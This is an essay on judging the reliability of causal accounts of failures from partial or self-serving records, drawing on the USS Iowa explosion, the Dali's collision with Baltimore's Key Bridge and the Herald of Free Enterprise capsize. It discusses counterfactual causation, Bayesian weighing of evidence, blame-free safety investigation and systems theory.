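# How far accounts of why something failed can be trusted when records are partial or self-serving

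## What a causal account claims

A causal account of a failure is a statement of what happened, what caused it and, where people or AI agents acted, why they acted as they did. Accident investigators, courts, companies and navies all write such accounts, usually from incomplete records and often with something to lose. An account is self-serving if its author gains when readers believe it, whether or not it is true. How far readers can trust an account depends first on what it claims. The 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa is a good case for examining those claims separately, because the US Navy, a committee of Congress and a national laboratory reviewed the same evidence and disagreed.

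### The explosion on the Iowa

On 19 April 1989 five bags of propellant ignited in the open breech of a 16-inch gun while the crew of the Iowa's second turret was loading it. Forty-seven sailors died, including everyone who could have described what happened at the gun. The Navy ran its own investigation and announced in September that Clayton Hartwig, the captain of the centre gun and one of the dead, had most probably set off the charge with a device hidden between the powder bags. According to *Battleships* (1991), a report by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, the Navy based this conclusion on residue on the projectile that the blast had jammed in the barrel and on an FBI psychological profile of Hartwig.

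Navy investigators first took the residue for the remains of an electronic timer. When the FBI's laboratory could not find one, they settled on a chemical igniter containing steel wool. GAO asked the Department of Energy's Sandia National Laboratories to check the work. Sandia's final results, printed in GAO's *U.S.S. Iowa Explosion* (1991), count against the igniter on nearly every point. Its engineers found the same steel-wool fibres, with similar traces of calcium and chlorine, on the projectiles from the left and right guns, whose closed breeches had kept the blast out, and in grooves of the centre projectile that a metal seal had protected. The fibres had sharp edges, though the fireball should have melted them. When the Navy set off test charges with a chemical igniter, they left hardly any steel wool on the projectile but far more chlorine.

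Sandia also found a way the explosion could have been an accident. A hydraulic rammer normally pushes the powder bags in at one or two feet per second and stops at least 17 inches short of the projectile. On the Iowa, it had pushed the bags against the projectile. Some bags had a few loose pellets lying sideways on top to bring them up to weight, and ramming the bags hard enough can crack these pellets and throw hot fragments into the black powder of the next bag. Sandia showed this at small scale. *How Sandia helped clear fallen sailor's name*, in Sandia Lab News, recounts that the bags ignited in a full-scale Navy test in Virginia on 24 May 1990. The Navy stopped firing the guns and reopened the investigation.

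None of this proved that the explosion was an accident. Sandia could establish that the overram happened but not how fast it was, and ignition depends on speed. It called a high-speed overram only a "possible cause". In October 1991 the Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Frank Kelso, announced that "the exact cause cannot be determined" and expressed regret to Hartwig's family (Los Angeles Times, *Navy Apologizes for Tying Sailor to Blast*, 1991). He also maintained that no plausible accidental cause had emerged. Later writers have simplified this outcome. In its own retrospective, Sandia writes that the Navy formally exonerated Hartwig, which is stronger than anything Kelso announced.

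The FBI profile fared about as badly as the residue. *APA's expert panel in the congressional review of the USS Iowa incident* (Poythress, Otto and colleagues, 1993) describes it as the primary support for the Navy's conclusion. The FBI called the method "equivocal death analysis". Its analysts interviewed nobody and worked from material that other investigators had gathered. The House Armed Services Committee asked 14 outside experts to review the profile, and 10 judged it invalid, according to *Panels Blast Navy's Findings on USS Iowa Explosion* (Roanoke Times, 1990).

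The FBI agents defended themselves by arguing that police work needs unequivocal opinions. They claimed a conclusive opinion in 42 of 45 such analyses. The psychologist David Canter (2000), in *Psychological autopsies*, worried about this figure because nobody had shown that two analysts given the same file would agree, let alone be right. He also notes that the outside experts' own assessments of Hartwig agreed only moderately, which is a reason to distrust confident claims about Hartwig's mind in either direction.

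### Three claims in one sentence

The statement "Hartwig blew up the turret because he wanted to die" contains three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- There is a sequence of events: someone put a device between two bags, the rammer pressed on it, the powder caught. The evidence for a sequence is physical traces, timings and witnesses.
- There is a claim about what made the difference, namely that without the device the gun would not have exploded. Traces alone cannot settle this. It takes experiments, or comparison with similar cases.
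- There is a claim about a state of mind. Here the evidence is what the person said, wrote and did, and it is usually the weakest of the three.

An inquiry can do well on one of these and fail on another. Sandia used gouges that the rammer chain had cut into the loading tray to work out how far in the rammer's head had stood, to within a tenth of an inch for a given state of its buffer. But the rammer's speed and the reason it went too far remained unknown.

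The Navy had divided the work along roughly these lines. A naval officer who reviewed the whole file for the magazine Proceedings in 1990 explains that Rear Admiral Richard Milligan had to find out what happened, a technical team how, and the Naval Investigative Service who. Problems arose when the answers began to depend on each other. Milligan testified that if the explosion was not an accident, it must have been intentional. The logic is valid, but the conclusion is only as reliable as his list of ruled-out accidents, which did not include the cracked pellets.

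The Navy had tested impact. It rammed bags at the speed meant for projectiles and dropped others from a 100-foot tower, and none ignited. But Sandia later estimated that a high-speed overram would ignite a randomly chosen charge about once in 70 times. At that rate, fifty full-speed tests in a row would produce nothing about half the time. (The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-029-4*, the Navy's own history of the case, adds that the early overram tests used bags of wooden pellets with powder only at the ends.)

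### The counterfactual test

Claims about what made the difference usually rest on the counterfactual test, under which a factor counts as a cause if the failure would not have happened without it, with the other factors unchanged. David Hume stated the idea in 1748, and the philosopher David Lewis built a full theory on it in 1973, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001).

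One failure can have many causes that pass the test. If Sandia's mechanism did destroy the turret, the bags would not have ignited without the fast ram, and most likely would not have ignited without the loose pellets. The man working the rammer was at his first live firing, and someone more experienced might have stopped in time. All three factors pass, and accepting one does not rule out the others, because the explosion needed them together. The test therefore does not support dividing a failure into percentages of cause that add up to 100, or calling one factor "the cause". Which factor people single out depends on what they want to do about the failure. An engineer will focus on the pellets (the Navy did redesign the bags to remove the loose layer), while someone who wants to hold a person responsible for the deaths will focus on the crew.

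The test also helps distinguish causes from clues. The car that lifts powder to the gun room was still up after the blast. This suggests that the ram was fast, since a slow ram would have given the car's operator 20 to 30 seconds to start lowering it, but the car's position did not cause the ram's speed.

The simple test sometimes gives the wrong answer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing this, holds back. Without the first assassin the dictator would have died anyway, so by the simple test the first assassin did not cause his death. Lewis solved this by tracing a chain of events in which each step depends on the one before. Such a chain connects the first assassin, but not the second, to the death. Backup systems and repeated errors raise the same problem in real accidents. Chance raises a different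 problem, because an experienced rammerman could also have overrammed the bags, though with lower probability, so nobody can claim that the explosion would not have happened with him. For these cases Lewis counted something as a cause if the chance of the effect would have been much lower without it.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) counts a factor as contributing if, without it, the accident or another contributing factor would probably not have occurred. Its *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* defines "probably" as a likelihood above 66 per cent. Judging each link separately lets investigators trace an accident back from a broken part to a training plan. But the ATSB acknowledges that the further back a factor lies, the weaker its tie to the accident. For example, if three links each hold with a probability of 70 per cent, independently of one another,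 the whole chain holds with a probability of only about 34 per cent.

### Weighing a piece of evidence

The counterfactual test defines what a causal claim means. Whether to believe the claim is a different matter, and for that the useful quantity is the likelihood ratio: how probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule for using it is a form of Bayes' theorem:

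posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on the claim before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds after it.

Invented numbers can show how much the residue on the Iowa's projectile supports the theory of a hidden device. The odds on a device start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. Someone who thinks a device would leave such residue 90 per cent of the time, and an ordinary gun 3 per cent of the time, has a likelihood ratio of 30, which raises the odds to 7.5 to 1, or 88 per cent. Then Sandia finds the same residue on neighbouring projectiles. If an ordinary gun in that turret also shows it 90 per cent of the time, the ratio is 1 and the odds go back to 1 to 4. The residue is still consistent with a device, but it is no longer evidence for one. The unmelted fibres and the low chlorine count against the Navy's theory, since both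 are less probable with an igniter than without (a ratio below 1).

The prior odds also need evidence. GAO counted six earlier fatal powder explosions in US battleship turrets since about 1900, all with accidental causes. That is a reason to start with low odds on sabotage, but not an overwhelming one, because the Navy had concluded that none of those causes could apply to the Iowa.

In August 1991 the Los Angeles Times' *Cause of Blast on Battleship Iowa Eludes New Probe* gave the probability that the explosion was an accident as perhaps one in 16, but Sandia's one in 16 was the upper estimate of how often a high-speed overram would set off a random charge. Getting from that figure to the probability of an accident would require knowing how often rammers overrun at speed and how often gun captains plant devices. Nobody knew either frequency, and both matter because a rare kind of accident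 can still be the best explanation if the alternative is rarer.

The same arithmetic shows that the profile lacked a comparison with other gunners. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, Hartwig owned a book about dirty tricks, often talked about ways of dying and had insured his life in favour of a shipmate. A man planning to blow up his turret might do all that, but we also need to know roughly how many other young gunners would have looked just as suspicious after the same search by people who already knew that the turret had exploded. Without that estimate, there is no likelihood ratio and no way to tell whether the profile should have affected anyone's judgment. Hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more foreseeable once it is known, makes such searches less reliable.

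### Defective records

Everything so far takes the evidence at face value, but much of the record on the Iowa was incomplete. Crew members threw damaged equipment overboard without listing it and moved the bodies before anyone had properly recorded their positions. GAO could not tell whether the turret's crew had adequate training, because the records had burned, had never existed or could not be found. A gap like this should lower confidence in every version of events. It favours one version only if somebody had a reason to create it. That is the basis for adverse inference, the conclusion that withheld or destroyed evidence would have harmed the party that held it.

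An altered record is more dangerous than a gap because it can supply evidence for something that never happened, even when nobody intends it to. Workers used large amounts of the gun's ordinary cleaning fluid to free the jammed projectile. The fluid contains some of the same compounds as brake fluid, and Navy analysts later took those compounds for traces of the igniter.

A record selected by an interested party can mislead even if every item in it is genuine. Milligan's report left out that Hartwig's insurance policy was more than two years old. One sailor implicated Hartwig under intense questioning and retracted the statement when asked to sign it, but it kept appearing in Navy documents and testimony to Congress with no mention of the retraction. For a selected record, the likelihood ratio should instead compare how probable it is that the author would present an item if the claim were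 true with how probable it is if the claim were false. If the author would have presented the item either way, it is almost no evidence for the claim.

An account can have these defects without anyone having lied. To lie is to assert what one believes to be false, meaning others to believe it. An omission can mislead even if every sentence is true, and someone who makes a sincere error believes what they say. The same false impression can involve more than one of these defects as it passes up a hierarchy. Whoever dropped the retraction from the file made an omission, but the admiral who then cited the sailor's statement in endorsing Milligan's report may never have known about the retraction. If so, he made a sincere error. Errors also happen where nobody seems to gain from them. For example, the Navy's own history credits the test ignition of May 1990 to Sandia, while both Sandia and GAO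 attribute it to the Navy.

The Navy's first account was certainly self-serving, since it cleared the guns, the powder and the battleship programme. *Navy's Leaky Probe*, a 1990 Christian Science Monitor editorial, blamed the inquiry's failure on an "overly self-protective attitude" more than on a deliberate whitewash, and that seems about right. Milligan testified that he had expected to find an accident. The reviewer for Proceedings, who had two feet of paper in front of him and no stated role in the inquiry, came away convinced. But a House subcommittee read the case against Hartwig and called it "only a hypothesis, and a tenuous one at that" (Los Angeles Times, 1990). The Navy's investigators were sincere and worked hard, but their account still suffered from their short list of possible accidents and their interest in the answer.

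There are four main views on how to explain failures better and whom to trust with the job. Safety investigators hold that an independent body that blames nobody will get closest to the truth, because people will talk to it. Systems theorists hold that failures grow out of the way an organisation and its technology normally work, so a search for the culprit or the broken part stops too soon. Defenders of adversarial inquiry prefer to rely on opposing parties who can demand each other's documents and question each other's witnesses. Those who run the system often argue that they should write the account themselves, because they understand the system best and already hold the records.

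## Safety investigation without blame

International rules already follow the safety investigators' view for aircraft and ships. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standard for investigating air accidents, makes prevention the sole objective and excludes blame and liability. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) Casualty Investigation Code, in force since 2010, does the same for ships. National bodies carry out the investigations. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) investigates accidents at sea, while the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also covers aircraft, railways, roads and pipelines. People who want an accident board for AI usually take the NTSB as their model. It can board a wreck, remove parts, and subpoena records and witnesses. It can recommend changes but cannot order them or punish anyone.

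### The case for leaving out blame

An engineer who expects a lawsuit has a reason to say "I didn't know" whether or not he knew, so his answer is little evidence of whether he knew. If telling the truth carries little risk for him, his answer is better evidence, and he may volunteer a mistake that left no other trace. A body that isn't trying to establish liability can also investigate causes for which nobody is liable, such as a bad design that met every rule. It has to be independent to do this well. The NTSB left the Department of Transportation in 1975 because its work includes criticising that department's agencies.

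The case for trusting safety investigations is strongest for their findings about machines. A modern ship or aircraft records the same event in several places, and broken parts carry marks of how they broke, so investigators can often work out what a lost record would have contained without relying on anyone's account.

People are more candid with investigators when their answers won't be used against them, so the rules limit how those answers can be used. Annex 13 requires states to keep witness statements and cockpit voice recordings out of other proceedings, unless a competent authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to the current investigation and future ones. US law bars the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages. It also forbids the NTSB to publish cockpit recordings, though the agency can release a transcript of the relevant parts. Pilots are recorded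 in the cockpit throughout their careers, and they have less reason to resist this or watch their words if the recordings are used only for safety.

The protection has limits. Litigants can use the facts that NTSB investigators collect, and the public docket includes interview transcripts, as the NTSB (2025) noted when it announced its board meeting on the container ship Dali. The law also does not protect people who lie, since knowingly giving a federal agency false information is a crime.

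### From wreckage to probable cause

The procedure is much the same for a ship and an aircraft:

1. Investigators secure the evidence. Recorders, fuel samples and switch positions come first, because repairs and restarts destroy them. Early interviews matter too, before witnesses have compared memories.
2. They build one timeline from several clocks. Each recorder and telephone system keeps its own time, so investigators look for an event that two of them captured, such as a power cut, and shift one record to match the other.
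3. They test parts, preferably the original hardware in the same configuration as in the accident, and compare them with undamaged copies.
4. Where a witness and a physical trace disagree about what a machine did, they usually prefer the trace. They still need the witness to learn what people saw and intended.
5. They eliminate rival hypotheses by asking what evidence each would have left.
6. They state a probable cause, meaning the cause that the evidence best supports, along with contributing factors. At the NTSB the board members vote on this in public.

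A list of possible causes can be incomplete, as it was in the Iowa investigation, so it is safer to have positive evidence for the favoured cause as well as evidence against its rivals. Finding that positive evidence can take a lot of work, as it did in the Dali investigation.

### What the Dali's recorder lost

At 1:25 a.m. on 26 March 2024 the Dali, a 984-foot ship outbound from Baltimore, lost its lights and steering about 3,200 feet from the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Four minutes and nine seconds later it struck a pier and brought down much of the bridge, killing six road workers. The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) gives the sequence almost second by second.

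The failure began in the low-voltage network, which fed the lights, the steering pumps and the main engine's cooling pumps. Eight seconds after the blackout, the engine shut down automatically for lack of cooling water pressure and never restarted. The ship's electrician restored low-voltage power by hand after 58 seconds. At 1:27:04 the power failed again, this time for about half a minute.

The Dali's voyage data recorder, the ship's equivalent of an aircraft's black box, had a battery for the bridge microphones but not for the unit that stored heading, speed, rudder position and other sensor data. This unit stopped three seconds into the first blackout and resumed when the electrician restored power, so it missed about 55 seconds. The emergency generator should have taken over within 45 seconds but took 70. It was running by the second blackout, and the recorder lost no data then.

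Investigators filled much of the gap with data from the ship's automatic identification system, a transmitter that had backup power and kept broadcasting position, speed, heading and rate of turn. It does not broadcast rudder position, but electrical evidence showed that none of the three steering pumps had power, so the rudder must have stayed in the middle. Yet when the pilot asked whether the ship still had steering, the second mate and the helmsman told him it did, and the helmsman later reported holding the helm hard over to port. They seem to have been sincerely mistaken, and an inquiry with only their testimony might have blamed the pilot's orders.

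Other losses were permanent. The recorder picked up only the bridge's side of telephone calls, so the engine room's replies are missing. It also mixed several microphones into shared channels, where alarms drowned out speech. The manufacturer's software exported six hours of audio as 2,160 separate files.

### How they found the wire

Two interchangeable transformers could feed the low-voltage network, each through its own circuit breakers. On 1 April, investigators and engineers from the shipbuilder, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, tried to put the transformer in use during the accident back in service, but its high-voltage breaker would not close. On 10 April, a Hyundai specialist got the breaker to work several times. It then tripped once during a changeover, and Hyundai attributed this to a false alarm unrelated to the accident. The team had no explanation for the blackout, so they left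 the transformer running to see whether the fault would return.

The blackout recurred two days later. The crew switched to the other transformer, which ran without trouble until 22 April. The team then reconnected the suspect transformer with power analysers attached, and on 29 April the network blacked out again. As on the night of the accident, no alarm preceded either blackout.

Both blackouts happened during about 7 days of running on the suspect transformer, and none happened during at least 16 days on the other. If the choice of transformer made no difference, the chance of both happening in those 7 of the 23 days would be about 9 per cent, which gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 11 in favour of a fault on the suspect side.

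Readings from the analysers suggested a problem with the high-voltage breaker. Hyundai's engineers checked its control circuit wire by wire and found one loose in its terminal block, one of thousands of small plastic connectors on the ship. The wire carried the current that held the breaker closed. If the current stopped, the breaker opened as though someone had turned its switch, which is why the monitoring system raised no alarm. When the team pulled the wire out, the breaker opened at once, the low-voltage network lost power and the protection relays logged no fault, whereas the breaker worked when the wire was firmly in place.

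Investigators rarely get to run a counterfactual test on the actual machine, as they did here. The test showed that a disconnected wire could cause this kind of blackout. To find out whether the wire had been loose before anyone touched it, the NTSB examined the block and wire in its laboratory. A printed label sleeve covered the collar at the wire's tip, making it too thick to go fully into the clamp. A neighbouring wire from the same block reached the bottom of an identical connector, but this one stopped short. Burn marks on the clamp and tip showed that current had jumped a gap between them. The tip had probably been resting against the closed clamp, where any vibration could break the contact.

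The team removed and reinserted the wire several times in tests before it reached the laboratory, and the NTSB attributes four of the five gouges on its tip to those tests. I doubt this affects the conclusion much, because the tests would not explain the two blackouts in April, and the breaker has not tripped since.

### Ruling out the rest

The NTSB ruled out weather, crew qualifications, alcohol and drugs, bad fuel and the bridge's steel design. When evidence came from someone with a stake in the findings, the NTSB also had a second source. The master and chief engineer gave the first alcohol tests to everyone aboard, including themselves, and an outside firm tested the remaining crew that afternoon. An independent laboratory tested fuel samples taken by the owner's representatives, then a wider set of samples from all the tanks.

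The NTSB's exclusion of two earlier blackouts is more debatable. The Dali had lost power twice in port the day before, and the NTSB decided that those blackouts had not affected the ship's ability to sail. But after the second one, the crew switched to the transformer with the loose wire, which had been idle for at least seven months. If they had stayed on the other transformer, that wire would probably have had no effect that night. By the counterfactual test, the port blackouts arguably belong in the causal account, even though they damaged nothing. The NTSB was asking a narrower question, whether the ship was fit to leave.

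The NTSB found that the probable cause began with "a loose signal wire connection", which led to the loss of propulsion and steering close to the bridge. It listed the short time available, the lack of protection for the bridge and the failure to warn the workers as contributing factors. It could not tell whether the wire had slipped out before that night or at the moment of the blackout. It also never established why the emergency generator was late, since the generator passed every later test.

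The Dali was a favourable case for this method because the ship survived, the electrical fault kept coming back and investigators could work on it for a month. In 79 of 328 other bridge strikes by large ships between 2002 and 2023, the Coast Guard's reports gave no cause or listed it as unknown. Most of those inquiries were much smaller, but they are a reason to be careful with the claim that investigators "usually" find the cause.

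### The fuel pump, and what the companies said

The second blackout had a different cause. Two generators were getting their fuel from a flushing pump, a device for cleaning out pipes. The pump has no backup and does not restart by itself after a power cut. When the first blackout stopped the pump, the generators slowly ran short of fuel. The ship's chief engineer and his predecessor told the NTSB that the crew had relied on this pump for at least seven months. According to the crew, cleaning the proper fuel system would have taken days.

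Synergy Marine, the operator, had no policy on the pump. Its technical managers told investigators they had not known about the practice and would not have accepted it. Grace Ocean, the owner, had modified the fuel system in 2020 to meet emissions rules, and the change made this use of the pump possible. Hyundai described checking its wiring by "shaking off the lines" by hand, and pointed out that the first owner and a classification society had approved the ship's tests. It also acknowledged, against its own interest, that it had no specific instructions or training for the technicians who installed such switchboards.

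In May 2026 federal prosecutors made the pump central to a criminal case against two Synergy companies and Radhakrishnan Karthik Nair, the Dali's technical superintendent ashore. They allege that with the proper pumps the ship would have regained power in time to pass safely under the bridge, according to the Department of Justice's *Foreign Operators and Technical Superintendent of M/V Dali Indicted*. The NTSB had made a weaker claim, that the proper pumps would likely have prevented the second blackout, and it did not list the flushing pump among the factors contributing to the crash.

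The wire and the pump can both be causes, as with the rammer and the loose pellets on the Iowa, so the two accounts are compatible. But finding the loose wire does not help prove the prosecutors' claim, which depends on showing that steady power for the last two minutes would have been enough for the ship to miss the pier. The main engine was already off and needed a manual restart, and one steering pump kept running on emergency power through the second blackout.

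Synergy and Grace Ocean called the allegations "unfounded and strenuously denied", according to CBS News' *Judge denies request to delay civil trial for owner, operator of ship*. They also agreed to pay Maryland $2.25 billion in a settlement that left the state's claims against Hyundai open. CBS News' *Lawyers for Key Bridge collapse victims blast Dali operator for alleged coverup* reports that in the remaining civil case, both companies maintained that the disaster was beyond their control and relied on an 1851 law that would limit their liability to about $44 million.

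No court had ruled on the cause by the end of July 2026. The judge postponed the civil trial in early June, and the criminal trial is set for 4 October 2027 (CBS News' *Criminal trial set for October for operator of ship*). The Synergy companies pleaded not guilty on 31 July to a revised indictment (WCBM's *Key Bridge collapse* (2026)). The only admission came from the chief engineer, Karthikeyan Deenadayalan. Prosecutors had charged him with failing to tell the Coast Guard about the pump and had filed notice of an agreement to defer his prosecution (the Associated Press' *Cargo ship's chief engineer charged in 2024 Francis Scott Key bridge collapse* (2026)). He admitted the violation on 18 June (Soisson's *Key Bridge collapse probe* (2026)).

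### Can the parties steer the inquiry?

Critics of this kind of investigation point out that the people who know a machine best often work for whoever built or ran it. The NTSB depends on these people, and invites organisations with useful technical knowledge to join its investigations as parties. The Dali investigation had eight, including Synergy, Grace Ocean, Hyundai, the pilots' association and the Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the bridge. Parties may send technical staff but no lawyers or insurers. Their staff work under NTSB leaders, see the factual evidence and may propose findings, but they take no part in the final analysis or in writing the report.

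These limits do not remove the risk, because a party can influence an inquiry long before the analysis begins. Hyundai's engineers did much of the fault-finding on Hyundai's own switchboard and downloaded the alarm data themselves, so they had the opportunity to overlook a badly labelled wire if they had wanted to.

But they found it, and the discovery counted against their employer, so it deserves some of the extra trust we give a statement against interest. The arrangement also brought rivals together, which gave Synergy and Hyundai good reason to watch what the other did with the switchboard. When Hyundai dismissed the trip on 10 April as a false alarm, the investigators could leave the transformer on and wait.

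No single party seems to have shaped the board's conclusions either. The board criticised Hyundai's wiring, Synergy's supervision and the Maryland authority, which had never assessed the bridge's risk of collapse. That risk was almost 30 times the accepted threshold. The authority still blamed the collapse solely on the Dali (CBS News' *Loose wire on ship may have led to Baltimore Key Bridge collision*).

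The objection is much stronger for claims about what people knew. In its analysis, the NTSB stated as fact that Synergy's superintendents and managers "were unaware" of how the crew was using the pump, though its own file contained reasons for doubt. Synergy staff were in touch with the ship at least daily and could monitor its equipment remotely, and a company inspection in August 2023 had photographed the flushing pump's gauges showing pressure. The NTSB treated this as inadequate oversight. One board member, Michael Graham, added that the underlying problem with safety management lay in international rules rather than with Synergy, whose system exceeded them.

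Six months later prosecutors charged Nair with lying to the NTSB about this point. They also allege that references to the pump were removed from documents, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Indicts Operator and Supervisor of Dali on Multiple Criminal Charges* (2026). These are still allegations, and Nair remains in India. If they are true, a party did mislead the inquiry by concealing what its managers knew, which no laboratory could have tested. Even if they are false, the NTSB should have written that the managers said they were unaware.

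The case also casts doubt on the promise that investigating without blame will produce candour. NTSB investigators interviewed the crew over eight months and learned about the pump from the engineers who used it. CBS News reports that in the civil case the captain invoked his right against self-incrimination, and a lawyer for the claimants told the judge that basically everyone from the engine control room would not testify. The safety inquiry clearly got more out of the crew than the lawsuit did, although the same lawyer said he had not found the earlier interview transcripts credible. But Deenadayalan, who had helped explain the pump to the NTSB, has since admitted a federal violation over it. Whatever evidence the prosecutors relied on, his case gives the next chief engineer in his position a reason to tell safety investigators less.

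## The systems view of causes

The NTSB excluded the Dali's in-port blackouts from its explanation of the crash because of the question it chose to ask. Systems theorists argue that every investigation involves such choices, and that investigators often make them without noticing.

Four writers have done the most to develop the argument: Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who began with control systems for hazardous plants; Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist; Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners; and Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. They argue that even if every cause in a report is real, a failure has far more causes than a report has room for. The ones it includes depend on what the investigators expected, what they thought someone could fix and where they stopped looking. An interested party can therefore influence what readers conclude just by choosing where to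 stop.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

The Herald of Free Enterprise was a British car ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, on 6 March 1987, about 20 minutes after leaving her berth. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) summary page, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), gives the death toll as 193, five more than the official report had confirmed in September 1987. It lists the founding of the MAIB in 1989 as one outcome of the investigation.

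Mr Justice Sheen, who held that investigation, found that the ferry had gone to sea with her bow doors open. Water poured onto the main car deck, which had no bulkheads to stop it running to one side. The assistant bosun, Mark Stanley, should have closed the doors but was asleep in his cabin. The bosun had been near the doors and did not think closing them was his job. The chief officer, Leslie Sabel, was supposed to make sure they were secure, but he was also due on the bridge. The master, David Lewry, could not see the doors from there and had no warning light. Under his standing orders, he was to assume the ship was ready for sea unless someone reported a problem.

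Other causes came earlier. In 1985 the master of a sister ship asked for lights to show whether the doors were shut, and managers ashore ridiculed the idea. The ferry was built for the Calais route. At Zeebrugge the loading ramp could not reach her upper car deck at high spring tides, so the crew lowered the bow with ballast water, and she sailed with the bow still low. She carried one deck officer fewer than on the Calais run, and the company's manager at Zeebrugge had demanded that ships leave 15 minutes early. Sheen found Stanley, Sabel, Lewry and the company at fault, and said the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

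### Where the search stops

An investigator who works backwards from the capsize could stop at any of these points. Rasmussen argued in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that finding the causes of an accident depends on a pragmatic stop rule. People stop when they run out of information, when they reach something abnormal but familiar that seems to explain what followed, or when they reach something they know how to fix.

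A search that ends with Stanley feels finished because a sleeping crewman is a familiar problem with an obvious remedy. Going further is also hard, because it means explaining why he did what he did, and the evidence for that is usually weaker. The company's managers also had a reason to stop before the search reached their own replies about the lights.

When records are partial, missing information is the most troublesome reason to stop tracing causes. If nobody had kept the 1985 correspondence, the investigation would have stopped at the ship, and the crew's mistakes would have looked like the original cause. A party that controls the records can therefore influence where an honest investigator stops.

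Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, call the choice of stop rule arbitrary and conclude that the causes an investigation stresses depend largely on its assumptions about how accidents happen. "Arbitrary" is a bit strong, because investigators have good reasons to stop at a cause that a report's readers can act on, as long as the investigators explain that they stopped for that reason.

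Hollnagel's phrase for the influence of assumptions is "what you look for is what you find". He distinguishes three kinds of accident model:

- In a simple linear model, one event knocks over the next like a row of dominoes.
- A complex linear model adds weak defences and old management decisions, which combine with someone's mistake.
- In a non-linear model, several jobs vary in ordinary ways and the variations add up to a disaster, though no single part has failed.

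Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, looked for such models in eight investigation manuals. They compared the manuals' assumptions about how factors combine to cause or prevent accidents, the kinds of factor covered, and the steps set out for an investigation. All eight used complex linear models, and they generally covered people, technology, organisations and information. An investigator following one of them would look well beyond the last person to touch the controls, but would have little prompting to consider that the accident could have happened while everyone was doing their job in the usual way. The causes investigators identified typically became a list of specific problems to fix.

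Comparing the eight manuals gives good evidence of what investigators are instructed to look for, but weaker evidence of what they miss, since a good investigator can ignore the manual. Because all eight manuals used the same type of model, the comparison also cannot show that a different type would have led to different findings.

In practice, incident reports can cover a narrower range of causes than the manuals recommend. *Mental causal models of incidents communicated in licensee event reports* examined reports from Swedish nuclear plants on incidents with known human or organisational factors. The reports most often gave a single cause, and most of the rest described only two steps leading to the incident.

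Investigators with more time and independence do not necessarily consider a wider range of causes. In October 2010 a patient recovering from heart surgery in a Swedish university hospital died during the night, hours after staff had moved the patient to another intensive care unit because beds were running short. The hospital investigated for 4 months and wrote 14 pages. The health regulator took 24 months and wrote 18, and the national accident investigation authority took 33 months and wrote 81. In *One event, three investigations*, Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017) found that all three explained the death by departures from normal practice close to the patient and shortly before the death, though the researchers had thought that bodies with such different roles might identify different causes.

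If the three bodies shared an idea of what a cause looks like, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. But the nearby causes may really have been the important ones. Wrigstad and colleagues classified the causes given in each report by where in the organisation they lay and how long before the death they occurred. This does not show whether a search further back would have found better ones.

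### Why it made sense at the time

Dekker (2017) is mainly concerned with investigations that stop at a person. He contrasts an old view, in which human error is the conclusion of an investigation, with a newer one, in which it is "a symptom of trouble deeper inside a system" and the starting point. He argues that listing what people should have noticed explains very little, because they would have noticed it if the situation had looked to them as it does to the investigator. In his view, the investigator's job is to find out why the action made sense to the person at the time.

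Investigators using his method first lay out the events in order, with times, and divide them into episodes. For each episode they establish what the person could have seen and heard, then what he or she knew, was trying to do and was paying attention to. They explain the behaviour in general terms, such as a conflict between two duties, only after these steps. They leave out anything that became clear later, to limit hindsight bias.

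Sabel's departure from the car deck is a good test. It looks careless to anyone who knows that the doors stayed open. But the company's written procedures wanted the officer of the watch on the bridge about 15 minutes before sailing, which conflicted with staying to watch the doors, and there was pressure to leave early. Sabel also told the inquiry that he had seen someone he took to be Stanley heading for the door controls. If so, leaving made good sense. Sheen did not accept that recollection as accurate. (Sabel had been badly injured in the capsize, so this may have been an honest error.)

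The evidence about procedures and the demand for early sailings deserves more trust than the reported glimpse of Stanley. The former was written down before there was an accident to explain, while the latter came from a man whose career was at stake. Dekker's method is much more reliable for establishing what a person could have known than what they did know or intend, because almost anyone can make their own conduct sound reasonable afterwards, and an investigator who sets out to find it reasonable may help them.

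### Five methods

Analysts have turned these ideas into step-by-step methods. *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008) classifies such methods by the kind of system they suit, based on how tightly the system's parts depend on each other and how easy the system is to describe. A method that works for a jammed conveyor belt may be a poor choice for a nuclear plant.

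Five whys, which comes from Toyota's factories, is the simplest method. The analyst writes down the loss, asks why it happened, and keeps asking why of each answer, for about five rounds, until the answer is something the organisation can change. The Herald capsized because water got onto the car deck, because the bow doors were open, because Stanley had not closed them, because he was asleep, because nobody had made sure he was up for departure. The remedy is then a better way of waking the crew. But it is also true that she sailed with the doors open because Lewry did not know they were open, because he had no warning light, because managers had dismissed the request for one. That puts the remedy at head office. The method gives no reason to prefer one branch over the other, so an analyst with a stake in the answer can very easily steer it. Both branches also leave out the low bow and the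 undivided deck.

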